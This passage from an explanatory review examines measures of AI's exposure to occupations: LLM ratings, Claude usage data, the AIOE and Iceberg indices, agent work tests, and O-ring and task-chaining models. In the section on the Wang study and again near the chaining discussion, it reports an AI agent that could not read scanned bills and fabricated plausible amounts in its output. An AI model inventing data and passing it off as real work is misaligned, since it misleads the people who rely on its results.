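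Fitting the index to Claude usage lowers the count from 39.0 to 30.1 million at half credit. The procedure weights the seven models so that their combined ratings match recorded use as closely as possible. Because 92% of tasks have no recorded use, the fit favors whichever model gives the lowest ratings, so the drop has little to do with what AI can do. Qwen3, which had the lowest average rating, got about half of the total weight, and two models got none.

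The choice also affects who appears to be at risk. Under the 2023 ratings, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers and 34.2% of the highest-paid fifth are in exposed occupations. Under the fitted index, the shares are 0.5% and 38.4%. A retraining program that relied on the fitted index would send more of its money to well-paid workers. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the version with equal model weights for describing capability rather than adoption. People who do the jobs have not checked the labels in either version.

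### Changing the rater

Yin, Vu and Persico found in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026) that mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between three models given the same rubric, and that agreement between the models was as low as 57%. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Michelle Yin reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on which of four models rated them.

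The 3.6-fold difference is in average scores, so it can't be compared directly with the thirteenfold range that δ produces in the number of workers above a cut-off. The averages from Eloundou and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. When δ goes from 0 to 1, their mean occupation score rises 3.3-fold with human labels (from 0.14 to 0.46) and 3.9-fold with GPT-4's (from 0.14 to 0.55). The choice of rater and the credit for unbuilt software thus seem to move the average by similar amounts. Much of the larger range in the number of workers comes from the cut-off.

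Raters don't always differ this much. The seven models used by Mouchel and colleagues gave average scores between 0.205 and 0.369 on the tasks used for fitting, less than a twofold range. Their shared evidence and instructions probably narrowed the range, and three of the seven come from the same model family.

The disagreement affects later research too. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate the effect of AI on employment in US counties, one model's ratings gave a significant negative effect and another's an insignificant positive one. They advise researchers to report results from several models. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes them calling the method "circular", since the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. Reporting several models shows how much the results vary, but finding out which model is right would require timing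 workers doing the tasks with and without AI.

### Scoring tasks by recorded use

Researchers don't have to guess when they have records of what people ask an AI system to do. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes how Anthropic matches conversations to work tasks for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. A classifier converts each conversation and each O*NET task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then assigns the conversation to the task whose numbers are closest.

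The match identifies a task, not the user's job. The June 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. When a manager asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula, the session counts toward another occupation.

Anthropic turns these matches into what it calls observed exposure. As Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula, a task's score is the product of three terms:

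task score = *U* × *F* × *a*

*U* is 1 if the task has at least 100 work-related uses in the sample (about 0.0025% of traffic), and 0 otherwise. *F* is 1 if the task is E1 or E2 in the 2023 ratings, and 0 if it is E0. The last term, *a*, runs from 0.5, when people use Claude only as an aid, to 1, when they hand over the whole task. Claude itself estimated the time weights that turn task scores into an occupation's score.

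The first term creates a sharp cut-off, so a task with 99 uses scores 0, and one more use raises its score to at least 0.5. Because the threshold applies to total traffic, a task that a few thousand people in the country perform needs far more use per person to reach it than one that millions perform. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 work tasks in the November 2025 data from Claude's consumer service. Yet of the roughly 17,000 tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to observed exposure, only 1,288 scored above zero.

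The second term is a filter based on the 2023 ratings. If they put a task in E0, it scores 0 however often people use Claude for it. Only about 3% of Claude usage falls on such tasks, which is good evidence for the rubric because E0 covers close to half of all tasks. But the filter makes any later comparison between the ratings and observed exposure partly circular, so Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks that pass it. Among these, the 2023 ratings were hardly better than chance at identifying the ones people use Claude for, with an AUC of 0.54. The team's own models reached 0.64 to 0.67.

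In Anthropic's March 2026 figures, computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers scored 67%, and 30% of workers were in occupations that scored zero, such as cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Claude use is concentrated in a few tasks but is spreading out. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of consumer conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026, according to The Decoder. The most common task in November was correcting software errors, which made up 6% of consumer conversations and about a tenth of the traffic from businesses that connect their own programs to Claude.

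The June survey gives a third estimate, alongside the theoretical and observed ones. Anthropic asked respondents what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were consistently higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure. The respondents were all Claude users, and roughly 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of US workers, so their answers probably overstate the share for the workforce as a whole. Anthropic also suggests that the answers differ from the occupation-level estimates because not everybody performs every task in an occupation. Arntz and colleagues had made the same point against occupation-level scores.

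The conversation has also become a less consistent unit of measurement. When people write a blog post in Claude's chat products, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, which works more independently, has a single human prompt. Conversations that build an app use more than three times as much text as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as much, but each counts as one conversation. A task's share of sessions can therefore differ from its share of the work. In a study of researchers that Anthropic published in November 2026, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6% of the researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

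### Who the users are

Claude's users are a poor sample of the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US jobs but, in the data that Yin and Ogut cite, 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of jobs and 0.7% of conversations. Collecting more conversations would not correct this imbalance, because they would come from the same kinds of people.

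To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure score. All ten used the 2023 ratings for what AI can do, but each used different data on how people use AI. These data came from Microsoft's Copilot and from several releases of Anthropic's consumer and enterprise data. Yin and Ogut then estimated how employment had changed since 2022 in more exposed occupations. The size of the estimate varied by a factor of 1.9. Replacing Anthropic's consumer data with its enterprise data reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that had both.

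They also reweighted the scores so that each occupation counted according to its share of employment rather than its share of conversations. This shrank the estimated effect on employment by 93% for the Anthropic-based score, which left it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% for the score based on Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce. The link that Anthropic had found between observed exposure and slower projected job growth shrank by 45%. If a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund were allocated using a ranking based on platform use, 39% of the money would go to occupations that the reweighted ranking did not identify as exposed.

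These corrections may go too far. Programmers are overrepresented among Claude's users partly because Claude is good at programming, and a measure of exposure should reflect that. Anthropic's measure should also be less sensitive to the number of users than Yin and Ogut's, because their score multiplies the ratings by an occupation's share of conversations, while Anthropic's formula doesn't count use beyond the first 100 cases. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted results as the two ends of a range, which is more cautious than taking either as the answer. The range still omits one kind of error, because no available data shows whether paralegals who use Claude do the same mix of tasks as those who don't.

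### How well exposure predicts adoption

*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared exposure scores with AI use reported by workers in a representative German survey, which avoids the problem of self-selected users. Exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in adoption between occupations.

Lindenlaub and colleagues' explanation is that firms and workers care whether AI is worth its cost, not just whether it can do the task. A tool that halves the time for a task may still not be worth using if the worker is productive relative to their wage or the tool is expensive to set up. They built an index that compares AI's productivity and cost with the worker's productivity and pay. It explained almost 60% of the variation and differed substantially from the exposure-only model for about 30% of workers. However, they inferred the cost of using AI for each task from observed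 adoption, so some of the improvement is built in. A fairer test would apply the same cost estimates to another country or a later year.

The 2023 ratings appear to match Claude usage more closely. Across occupations, their correlation with observed exposure is 0.64, so they account for about 41% of the variation. Part of the difference from the German result must come from the filter in Anthropic's formula, which sets usage to zero wherever the ratings are zero.

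Exposure appears to predict adoption best when the unit is a whole country. *The Jagged Global Economy* averages occupation scores over each country's workforce and finds that a 0.10 higher national score is associated with about twelve times as much Claude use per working-age person. But national income alone accounts for 77% of the variation in these scores, and people in rich countries have other reasons to use Claude more, such as better internet access and more money for subscriptions. As with Robinson's literacy figures, a strong pattern between large groups is weak evidence about the units inside them. A government that wants to know which of its occupations will take up AI would do better to rely on the German survey, where exposure explained 14% of the variation.

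## Skills and abilities as the unit

Some researchers rate O*NET's 52 abilities instead of its thousands of work tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans built the best-known score of this kind, the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021).

They began with ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation, language modeling and abstract strategy games. Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform judged how each application related to each ability, which gave every pair a value between 0 and 1. In an example from Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, oral comprehension has a value of 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. The exposure of an ability, A, is the sum of its ten values. An occupation's score is the weighted average over all 52 abilities:

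S = (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₅₂A₅₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂)

Each weight w is the ability's importance in the occupation multiplied by its prevalence, both taken from O*NET. Static strength has a prevalence of 0 for chief executives, so it does not affect their score.

The division in this formula changes the ranking substantially. Suppose reasoning has an exposure of 7 and a steady hand has an exposure of 2. If a physicist needs only reasoning and a surgeon needs both, with equal weights, the surgeon has the higher sum (9 against 7) but the lower average (4.5 against 7). In Felten and colleagues' data, surgeons ranked third and physicists fourth among all occupations before the division. Afterward, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons 387th. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries were at the top, and dancers and fitness trainers were at the bottom.

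The gig workers judged only whether an application and an ability were related, which is a weaker claim than saying that software can supply the ability. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that such relatedness differs from the time savings that Eloundou and colleagues asked about. Felten and colleagues take no position on whether AI will replace workers or help them.

### From a ranking to 40% of jobs

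Felten and colleagues rescaled their scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across occupations. Physicists' score of 1.35 is well above average, but it doesn't measure the share of their work exposed to AI. Using the index to estimate the share of jobs exposed requires choosing a cut-off score.

In *Gen-AI*, International Monetary Fund economists Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) counted an occupation as highly exposed if its score was above the median, then added up the people who work in such occupations. They found that about 40% of workers worldwide are in highly exposed occupations, with 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

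Because the cut-off is the median, roughly half of all occupations are highly exposed by definition. A country's share differs from half only because of how its workers are spread across occupations. Rich countries have more professionals and clerks, and poor countries have more farm workers. The 40% figure also doesn't measure progress in AI. If every value in the gig workers' table doubled, the ranking and the share of workers above the median would stay the same.

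Three months before *Gen-AI*, five of its eight authors (Pizzinelli and colleagues) wrote that the index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" of how many workers are exposed, and that attempting an absolute figure would not be prudent. *Gen-AI* repeats in its main text that the scores are relative, but its summary states the 40% without that caveat.

The cut-off between high and low exposure means little for occupations near it. Surgeons, for example, are almost exactly in the middle of the ranking. Pizzinelli and colleagues put them in the low-exposure group, while Cazzaniga and colleagues name them as an example of high exposure.

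The IMF economists then split the highly exposed occupations, again at the median, using a second index that estimates how far AI is likely to support workers rather than replace them. The index averages six components, including responsibility for others, the consequences of errors and the length of training, which Pizzinelli and colleagues chose by their own judgment. In advanced economies, 27% of workers are in exposed occupations that AI would probably support, and 33% are in those where replacement is more likely. The summary's warning that AI may harm about half of the exposed jobs in rich countries comes from this split, so it depends on both median cut-offs.

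Cazzaniga and colleagues also assumed that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) rebuilt the index from workers' reports and extended it to 108 countries by statistical prediction. Workers in low-income countries scored about 0.8 US standard deviations below those in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different work in different countries. The IMF's estimate of 26% for low-income countries is therefore probably too high, even by its own definition.

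### AI exposure or office work?

Most of the occupations at the top of the AIOE ranking are desk jobs. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested whether the index contains much information beyond whether a job is done at a desk. Rai compared it across 773 occupations with the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues and with a 2020 score by the economist Michael Webb, which measures how much the text of AI patents overlaps with job descriptions.

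| Score | Correlation with cognitive ability | Correlation with AIOE |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE | 0.85 | – |
| GPT-4 task ratings (Eloundou and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Patent overlap (Webb) | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The first two scores also had strong negative correlations with manual ability, −0.91 for AIOE and −0.83 for the GPT-4 ratings. The ten applications in AIOE were nearly interchangeable, since a single factor accounted for about 88% of their variation. Felten and colleagues had found that their scores stayed similar when they changed the set of applications, because all ten related most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities.

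In one of their own comparisons, accountants and mathematical technicians have the same share of cognitive abilities, 80%, yet accountants score at the 99th percentile and the technicians at the 68th. The difference comes from the remaining 20%, which for accountants is mostly sight, hearing and speech, while the technicians need more physical and manual ability. So besides cognitive content, the score here reflects how little the job depends on the body, which fits Rai's −0.91.

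Rai then found that occupations with higher AIOE scores or higher GPT-4 ratings pay more, but both relationships changed sign once Rai controlled for cognitive content. An apparent wage gap that had opened between more and less exposed occupations before ChatGPT's release shrank to almost nothing. The correlations are better evidence than the changes of sign, because when a score and a control variable correlate at 0.85, a regression has little information to separate their effects and the signs can be unstable.

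This doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. AI without robots ought to affect accountants more than roofers, so a good measure of exposure would also correlate with cognitive work. Some of the correlation is unavoidable because AIOE is an average of O*NET abilities, but this explanation doesn't apply to the GPT-4 ratings, which come from tasks. Webb's score avoids the overlap, but Rai did not test whether it measures AI better, and Pizzinelli and colleagues had found a positive correlation between it and AIOE.

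These scores are hard to use for detecting AI's effect on jobs, because a hiring slump in finance and technology would appear as a decline in "exposed" occupations whether or not AI caused it. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that exposure measures converge on high-wage jobs, but this agreement is less reassuring if the measures agree mainly about which jobs are cognitive.

### The Iceberg Index and 11.7% of wages

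*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses a catalog of products in place of the gig workers' judgments. The team listed more than 13,000 AI tools, such as coding assistants and software that automates office routines. A language model inferred which skills each tool could perform, and people reviewed the results. A skill counts as automatable if a tool exists that a language model can use to perform the relevant tasks.

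Each occupation gets a score between 0 and 100%, based on the importance and prevalence of its automatable skills. The score is then multiplied by the occupation's wages. If an occupation employs 1,000 people at $50,000 each and has a score of 20%, it contributes $10 million out of a wage bill of $50 million. For computing and technology occupations, this method gave 2.2% of all US wage value, or about $211 billion. Extending it to administrative, financial and professional work gave 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion. (The two figures don't quite match, since 11.7% of the $9.4 trillion labor market would be $1.1 trillion. The percentage may be an average over states.)

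Fortune's *MIT report* (2025) ran under a headline about AI being able to replace nearly 12% of the US workforce, although the article cautioned that the index does not forecast layoffs. The $10 million in the example equals 200 salaries, but it is spread over all 1,000 workers, each of whom still does work that the tools do not cover. MIT's answers to common questions explain that a score of 12% means 12% of an occupation's wage value, "not 12% of jobs". If wages were equal, an index of 11.7% could describe an economy where AI overlaps with 11.7% of everyone's work or one where it overlaps with all the work of 11.7% of people, and those economies would need quite different policies.

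Chopra and colleagues call their estimate of 11.7% an upper bound in one place and conservative in another. It could be too high because it assumes that a tool that performs a skill in one occupation can perform it in every other. It could also be too low because it leaves out robots and counts only products already on sale, using a catalog of tools from 2025. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

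Their checks support parts of the method. When they sorted states into three groups by the technology-only index and again by use of Claude, 69% of states landed in the same group both times, about twice what chance would give. But this check covers only the technology occupations behind the 2.2% figure, so it provides no direct evidence for the other occupations, which account for most of the 11.7%. Tennessee still adopted the full index in its 2026 AI Action Plan to monitor the state's workforce, according to the MIT Media Lab. The full index for Tennessee is 11.6%, compared with 1.3% for technology occupations alone.

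### Sixteen test items for 287 occupations

The studies so far infer what AI can do from ratings or product descriptions. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave agents actual work and used skills to keep the number of tests small. They filtered O*NET's 18,796 work tasks down to 2,131 that people do on computers, across 287 occupations. Five skills (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) covered 71.9% of these tasks. To represent the five skills, they chose 16 test items, such as checking attendance records, predicting stock prices and designing a company's web page.

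Three freelancers did each item, for a total of 48 human attempts. Four agent set-ups also tried every item: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on two different models. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On items that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per item, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. The agents wrote programs to do almost everything, including design. Some failures were hard to spot from the finished product. For example, one agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered them in a spreadsheet.

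These agents are more than a year old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The study's design remains more relevant. Because its unit is the skill, a result on attendance records counts as evidence about data analysis, and so about every occupation that uses data analysis. Otherwise, the 16 items would be evidence about only 16 pieces of work.

That inference holds only if success on the chosen items predicts success on other uses of the same skill. There are only about three items per skill, and an agent that could do just half of all data-analysis work would pass three randomly chosen items one time in eight. The skill must also be much the same in different jobs, so that an agent that can analyze attendance records can also analyze clinical data. Finally, the rest of the job must not prevent the agent from applying the skill. The 2,131 tasks come to about seven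 per occupation, compared with about twenty in O*NET as a whole, so the sample left out much of each job. The 71.9% measures how widely people use the five skills and does not depend on how the agents performed.

### Having the skills and doing the job

The main objection to using skills as the unit is that a worker or an AI system may have every skill a job needs and still be unable to combine them where the job requires it. Wang and colleagues recorded a data-analysis item on which Manus got stuck looking for the right files, a task not among the five skills, and never reached the analysis. When a person found the files first, the agent did the analysis correctly, and the item took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. A score for data analysis, whether high or low, would have been misleading because the agent had the skill but could not use it without help.

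Adding up skill scores hides this problem even when every score is right. For example, two hypothetical jobs each have ten tasks, and in both jobs writing matters as much as persuading people in person. AI can do the writing but not the persuading.

| | Skill-based score | Tasks AI can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks need only writing, five only persuasion | 50% | 5 of 10 |
| All ten tasks need both | 50% | 0 of 10 |

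Both jobs would have the same skill ratings in O*NET. Inferring the ability to carry out laboratory work from exams of biological knowledge involves a similar leap.

Defenders of the skill as a unit reply that people carry skills from one job to the next. Chopra and colleagues found that 85% of common career moves were between occupations with closely matching skill profiles. MIT Media Lab's *AI automates skills, not jobs* argues that change appears in skills before it reaches employment figures, so governments that track only jobs will notice it late. Skills are also what training programs teach. A college can offer a course in data analysis, but it could hardly offer one for each of 18,796 work tasks.

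The reply is convincing for people but less so for AI. Someone who moves from bookkeeping to auditing can already find a file, ask a colleague or notice that a number looks wrong, abilities no employer thinks to test for. Career moves are evidence that skills transfer together with these abilities, so they don't support the Iceberg Index's assumption that a tool that handles invoices in one occupation will handle them in another.

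## How dependence between steps changes the total

Exposure scores add up their units, but the chance of finishing a workflow comes from multiplying, because one failed step can spoil the result.

Suppose a workflow has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of completing the whole workflow is then pⁿ. With 32 steps, a 95% success rate per step gives 0.95³², or about 19%, while 99% gives about 72%. Raising the success rate of each step by 4 percentage points therefore raises the completion rate by about 53 points.

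Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps H that a system can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

If steps are independent and all of them must succeed, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. Scores on a benchmark of short test items can therefore seem to level off near 100% while the length of task the system can finish is still growing tenfold.

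Risk ratios also multiply across steps. Suppose AI raises success from 50% to 60% at each of five steps, a risk ratio of 1.2 per step. End-to-end completion rises from 3.1% to 7.8%, a risk ratio of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The absolute gain is under 5 percentage points, compared with 10 at a single step, so a reader needs the baseline as well as the ratio. If AI helped with only one of the five steps, the ratio for the whole task would stay at 1.2.

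### Retries, correlated success and bottlenecks

These results assume that there is one attempt at each step, that the steps are equally hard, and that people who succeed at one step are no more likely than others to succeed at the rest. The table shows the five-step example with one assumption changed at a time.

| | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each step, all independent | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
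| Up to three attempts at each step | 51% | 72% | 1.4 |
| Up to three attempts at the whole workflow | 9% | 22% | 2.4 |
| The same people succeed at every step | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Fifth step stays at 5% with or without AI | 0.31% | 0.65% | 2.1 |

Retrying single steps raises completion and lowers the risk ratio, because people without AI also eventually succeed. But people can only retry a step if they notice that it failed. If mistakes only show up in the finished product, they must repeat the whole workflow, and the ratio stays close to 2.5. AI might itself make retries possible, by making attempts cheaper or failures easier to spot. If people with AI had three attempts per step and people without it had one, their completion rates would be 72% and 3.1%, a risk ratio of 23.

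Correlation between success at different steps, like retries, raises the chance of completing the whole workflow. If half of the participants are skilled enough for every step and the rest for none, each step has a 50% success rate and so does the whole workflow. But correlation between repeated attempts makes retries less useful. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of data from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents. When a model attempted the same test item several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. A model that fails once is therefore more likely to fail again than the simple formula implies.

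A bottleneck lowers the chance of completing a task, and averaging success rates across steps hides this effect. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success and a fifth has 10%, the average is 74%, which would suggest a 0.74⁵, or 22%, chance of completing all five. Multiplying the actual rates gives 6.6%. Raising the four easy steps to 99% increases this only to 9.6%, whereas raising the hard step to 30% increases it to 19.7%. If nobody can do the hard step, AI's help with the others does not change the chance of completing the task.

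### The O-ring model and the worker's time

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this multiplication in 1993. He called it the O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of the output is the product of the quality of each task:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's point that, in this model, making one step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. For example, raising one of five steps from 50% to 60% raises the chance of completing all five by 0.6 percentage points when the other four are at 50%, and by 6.6 points when they are at 90%.

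*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. A lawyer has 40 hours for a legal case with four tasks. The quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1, and the quality of the case is the product of the four. If the lawyer spends ten hours on each task, each has a quality of 0.5, and the case has a quality of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Now suppose software takes over document review and does it at the same quality as the lawyer did. The lawyer can then spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three tasks, which raises their quality to 0.67. The quality of the case more than doubles, to 0.5 × 0.67³, or about 0.15.

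The lawyer still works 40 hours, and those hours are worth more, but a weighted sum would score this job as 25% exposed. A reader could easily conclude from that score that the firm needs a quarter fewer lawyers. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that linear exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that doing one well raises the value of doing the others well. In their model, workers' income can rise under partial automation.

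The effect ends once the worker cannot do the remaining tasks any better. After the software takes over a second task, the lawyer has 20 hours for each of the other two and does both at full quality. When the software takes over a third, the lawyer has 20 hours left over. The firm then needs fewer lawyers unless it finds more cases. Gans therefore treats demand as a separate question in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026).

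Many jobs also contain tasks that don't affect each other's quality. A paralegal's mistake in one client's affidavit doesn't make another client's trial preparation worse. O*NET does not record which tasks depend on each other, so we can't tell from it how many occupations fit the O-ring model. The O-ring argument is strongest against reading an exposure score as a forecast of job losses.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together to benefit, even when the machines improve smoothly. Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. In Gans's model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), a job splits when a machine has standardized interfaces and can widen when operating the machine requires the worker's knowledge of context. After such a change, a score based on the job's old bundle of tasks may no longer describe the work.

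### Chains with one check at the end

The order of the steps doesn't matter in the O-ring formula, but it does in the model of Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. A worker can do a step by hand or do it with AI and check the output. The third option is an AI chain, in which each step passes its output straight to the next and the worker checks only the last one. If any step fails, the worker runs the whole chain again. The expected time is

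(time for one request and check) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

where each q is the AI's probability of success at one step in the chain.

In Demirer and colleagues' example, the steps of a data science project are defining a business question, finding the data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The data scientist does the first and last steps by hand. AI does the middle three as a chain, and the data scientist checks the report.

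A hypothetical example shows why the chain should include finding the data. Suppose one request and check takes an hour, regardless of the chain's length. AI succeeds 80% of the time at finding the data and 90% of the time at each of the next two steps. The data scientist could find the data by hand in an hour.

| How to find the data | Calculation for the three middle steps | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|
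| By hand | 1 + 1/(0.9 × 0.9) | 2.23 |
| With AI and a separate check | 1/0.8 + 1/(0.9 × 0.9) | 2.48 |
| Inside the chain | 1/(0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) | 1.54 |

Taken alone, finding the data is faster by hand, at 1 hour compared with 1.25 hours using AI. Within the chain, using AI is faster as long as it finds the right data more than about 55% of the time, because the check on the report also covers this step and takes no extra time. A study that scored each step separately would have assigned this one to the human.

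Because one check can cover several consecutive steps, the position of the exposed steps also matters. Take a ten-step version of another of their examples, in which each step takes five hours by hand and one request and check takes an hour. AI always succeeds at five of the steps and succeeds one time in ten at the other five. If easy and hard steps alternate, the worker checks AI's output five times and does five steps by hand, which takes 30 hours. If the five easy steps come first, one check covers them all, and the job takes 26 hours. Half of the steps are exposed in both cases. The saving is only 13% because most of the time goes to the hard steps, but it matters more as AI becomes able to do more of them.

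Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over background research, slides and examples to AI in one block, but a tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student and so has no long run of steps to hand over.

Chaining can also produce sudden gains. In one two-step example, the quality of AI, α, is its probability of success at a step of standard difficulty. One step is long, needs little skill and has standard difficulty. The other is short and needs high skill, and AI succeeds at it with probability α⁶. Costs in the example include wages.

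| Quality of AI (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Two workers, no AI | 18 |
| 0.25 to 0.77 | AI helps with the long step | Falls from 18 to about 12.5 |
| Above 0.77 | One low-skilled worker runs both steps as a chain | Falls from about 12.5 to 2 |

Raising α from 0.25 to 0.77 saves about 5.5. Raising it from 0.77 to 0.9 saves another 8.3, because the firm no longer needs the skilled worker. An economist who extrapolated from the early savings would badly underestimate the later ones.

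This example depends heavily on the final check. At α = 0.77 the chain succeeds only 16% of the time, so the low-skilled worker runs it about six times and has to recognize every failure. Someone who couldn't do the skilled step may not be able to tell when AI has done it wrong. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the agent that invented amounts for bills it couldn't read still produced a tidy spreadsheet. If checkers miss such errors, firms will switch to chains too early or end up with worse output than the model assumes.

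### Three tests of the chaining model

Demirer and colleagues tested their predictions by treating each O*NET task as a step. They measured exposure with human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and actual AI use with Anthropic's records. O*NET does not order an occupation's tasks, so they asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to arrange them in the most reasonable sequence.

They first checked whether the tasks people do with AI are next to each other. Across 872 occupations, the average run of such tasks was 1.45 tasks long, at the extreme end of what 1,000 random reshufflings produced. The runs are still short, since an average of 1.45 means that more than half of them are a single task.

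People tend to use AI for a smaller share of their tasks when the exposed tasks are scattered among the others. Sales engineers, history teachers and supervisors of firefighters each have 25 tasks, with 32% exposed, but the share done with AI is higher in the occupations where the exposed tasks are more clustered. Across all occupations, a 10-point increase in an index of fragmentation was associated with a 1.4- to 2.3-point lower share of tasks done with AI.

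That result holds only when the index counts tasks that need additional software as exposed. With the stricter definition, which covers only tasks that a chatbot alone can speed up, there was no significant relationship. Demirer and colleagues reasonably point out that only 14% of tasks meet the stricter definition, which makes the estimate imprecise. The difference could also arise because the broader index partly measures how much work is exposed, rather than how scattered it is. That index tends to fall as more tasks become exposed through software, and the regression controls only for exposure to a chatbot alone.

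The last and most convincing test compares similar tasks in different occupations, which removes much of the variation in how suitable the tasks are for AI. People were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task immediately before or after. Using it for tasks two places away made no difference. The model predicts this pattern when chains are short.

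All three tests depend on GPT-5-mini's ordering. Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts and got similar results. The average rank correlation between orderings was 0.6, which means that two prompts agreed on the order of about 80% of task pairs. The reshuffling shows that the order is not random, but not that it matches real work. A language model might put similar tasks side by side, such as drafting a letter and editing a report, even if a worker does them on different days. This would produce clusters of AI use without any chaining. Observing workers or checking records of which tasks people hand over in a single request would settle the matter.

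### How errors build up in long sequences

The product rule and the chaining model both assume that a step's chance of success is the same wherever it occurs. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have been 86%.

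To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written themselves. Even when this history contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. The more mistakes they put into the history, the further accuracy dropped. Earlier mistakes also lowered the accuracy of larger models, but had little effect on models that reason before answering. The best of these reasoning models in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. By the formula for H, this corresponds to about 99.97% success per step.

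When agents do realistic work, one uncorrected mistake can also cause later errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), language models sorted every mistake in a set of failed runs into 88 categories. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the largest family, but only 35% of them were root causes. Most followed from a mistake several steps earlier that the agent had not corrected. Counting errors per step would therefore overstate the number of independent errors. The paper found that agents rarely correct their first mistake, but it may understate how often they do, because a sample of failed runs leaves out the runs that agents rescued. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, also describes failures that cluster at a particular stage of a run instead of spreading evenly.

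### A constant failure rate and later tests

Counting steps is difficult when nobody agrees on where one ends and the next begins. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this by measuring length in the time a person needs. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

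S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance at two days. The size of the unit makes no difference here, because one 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

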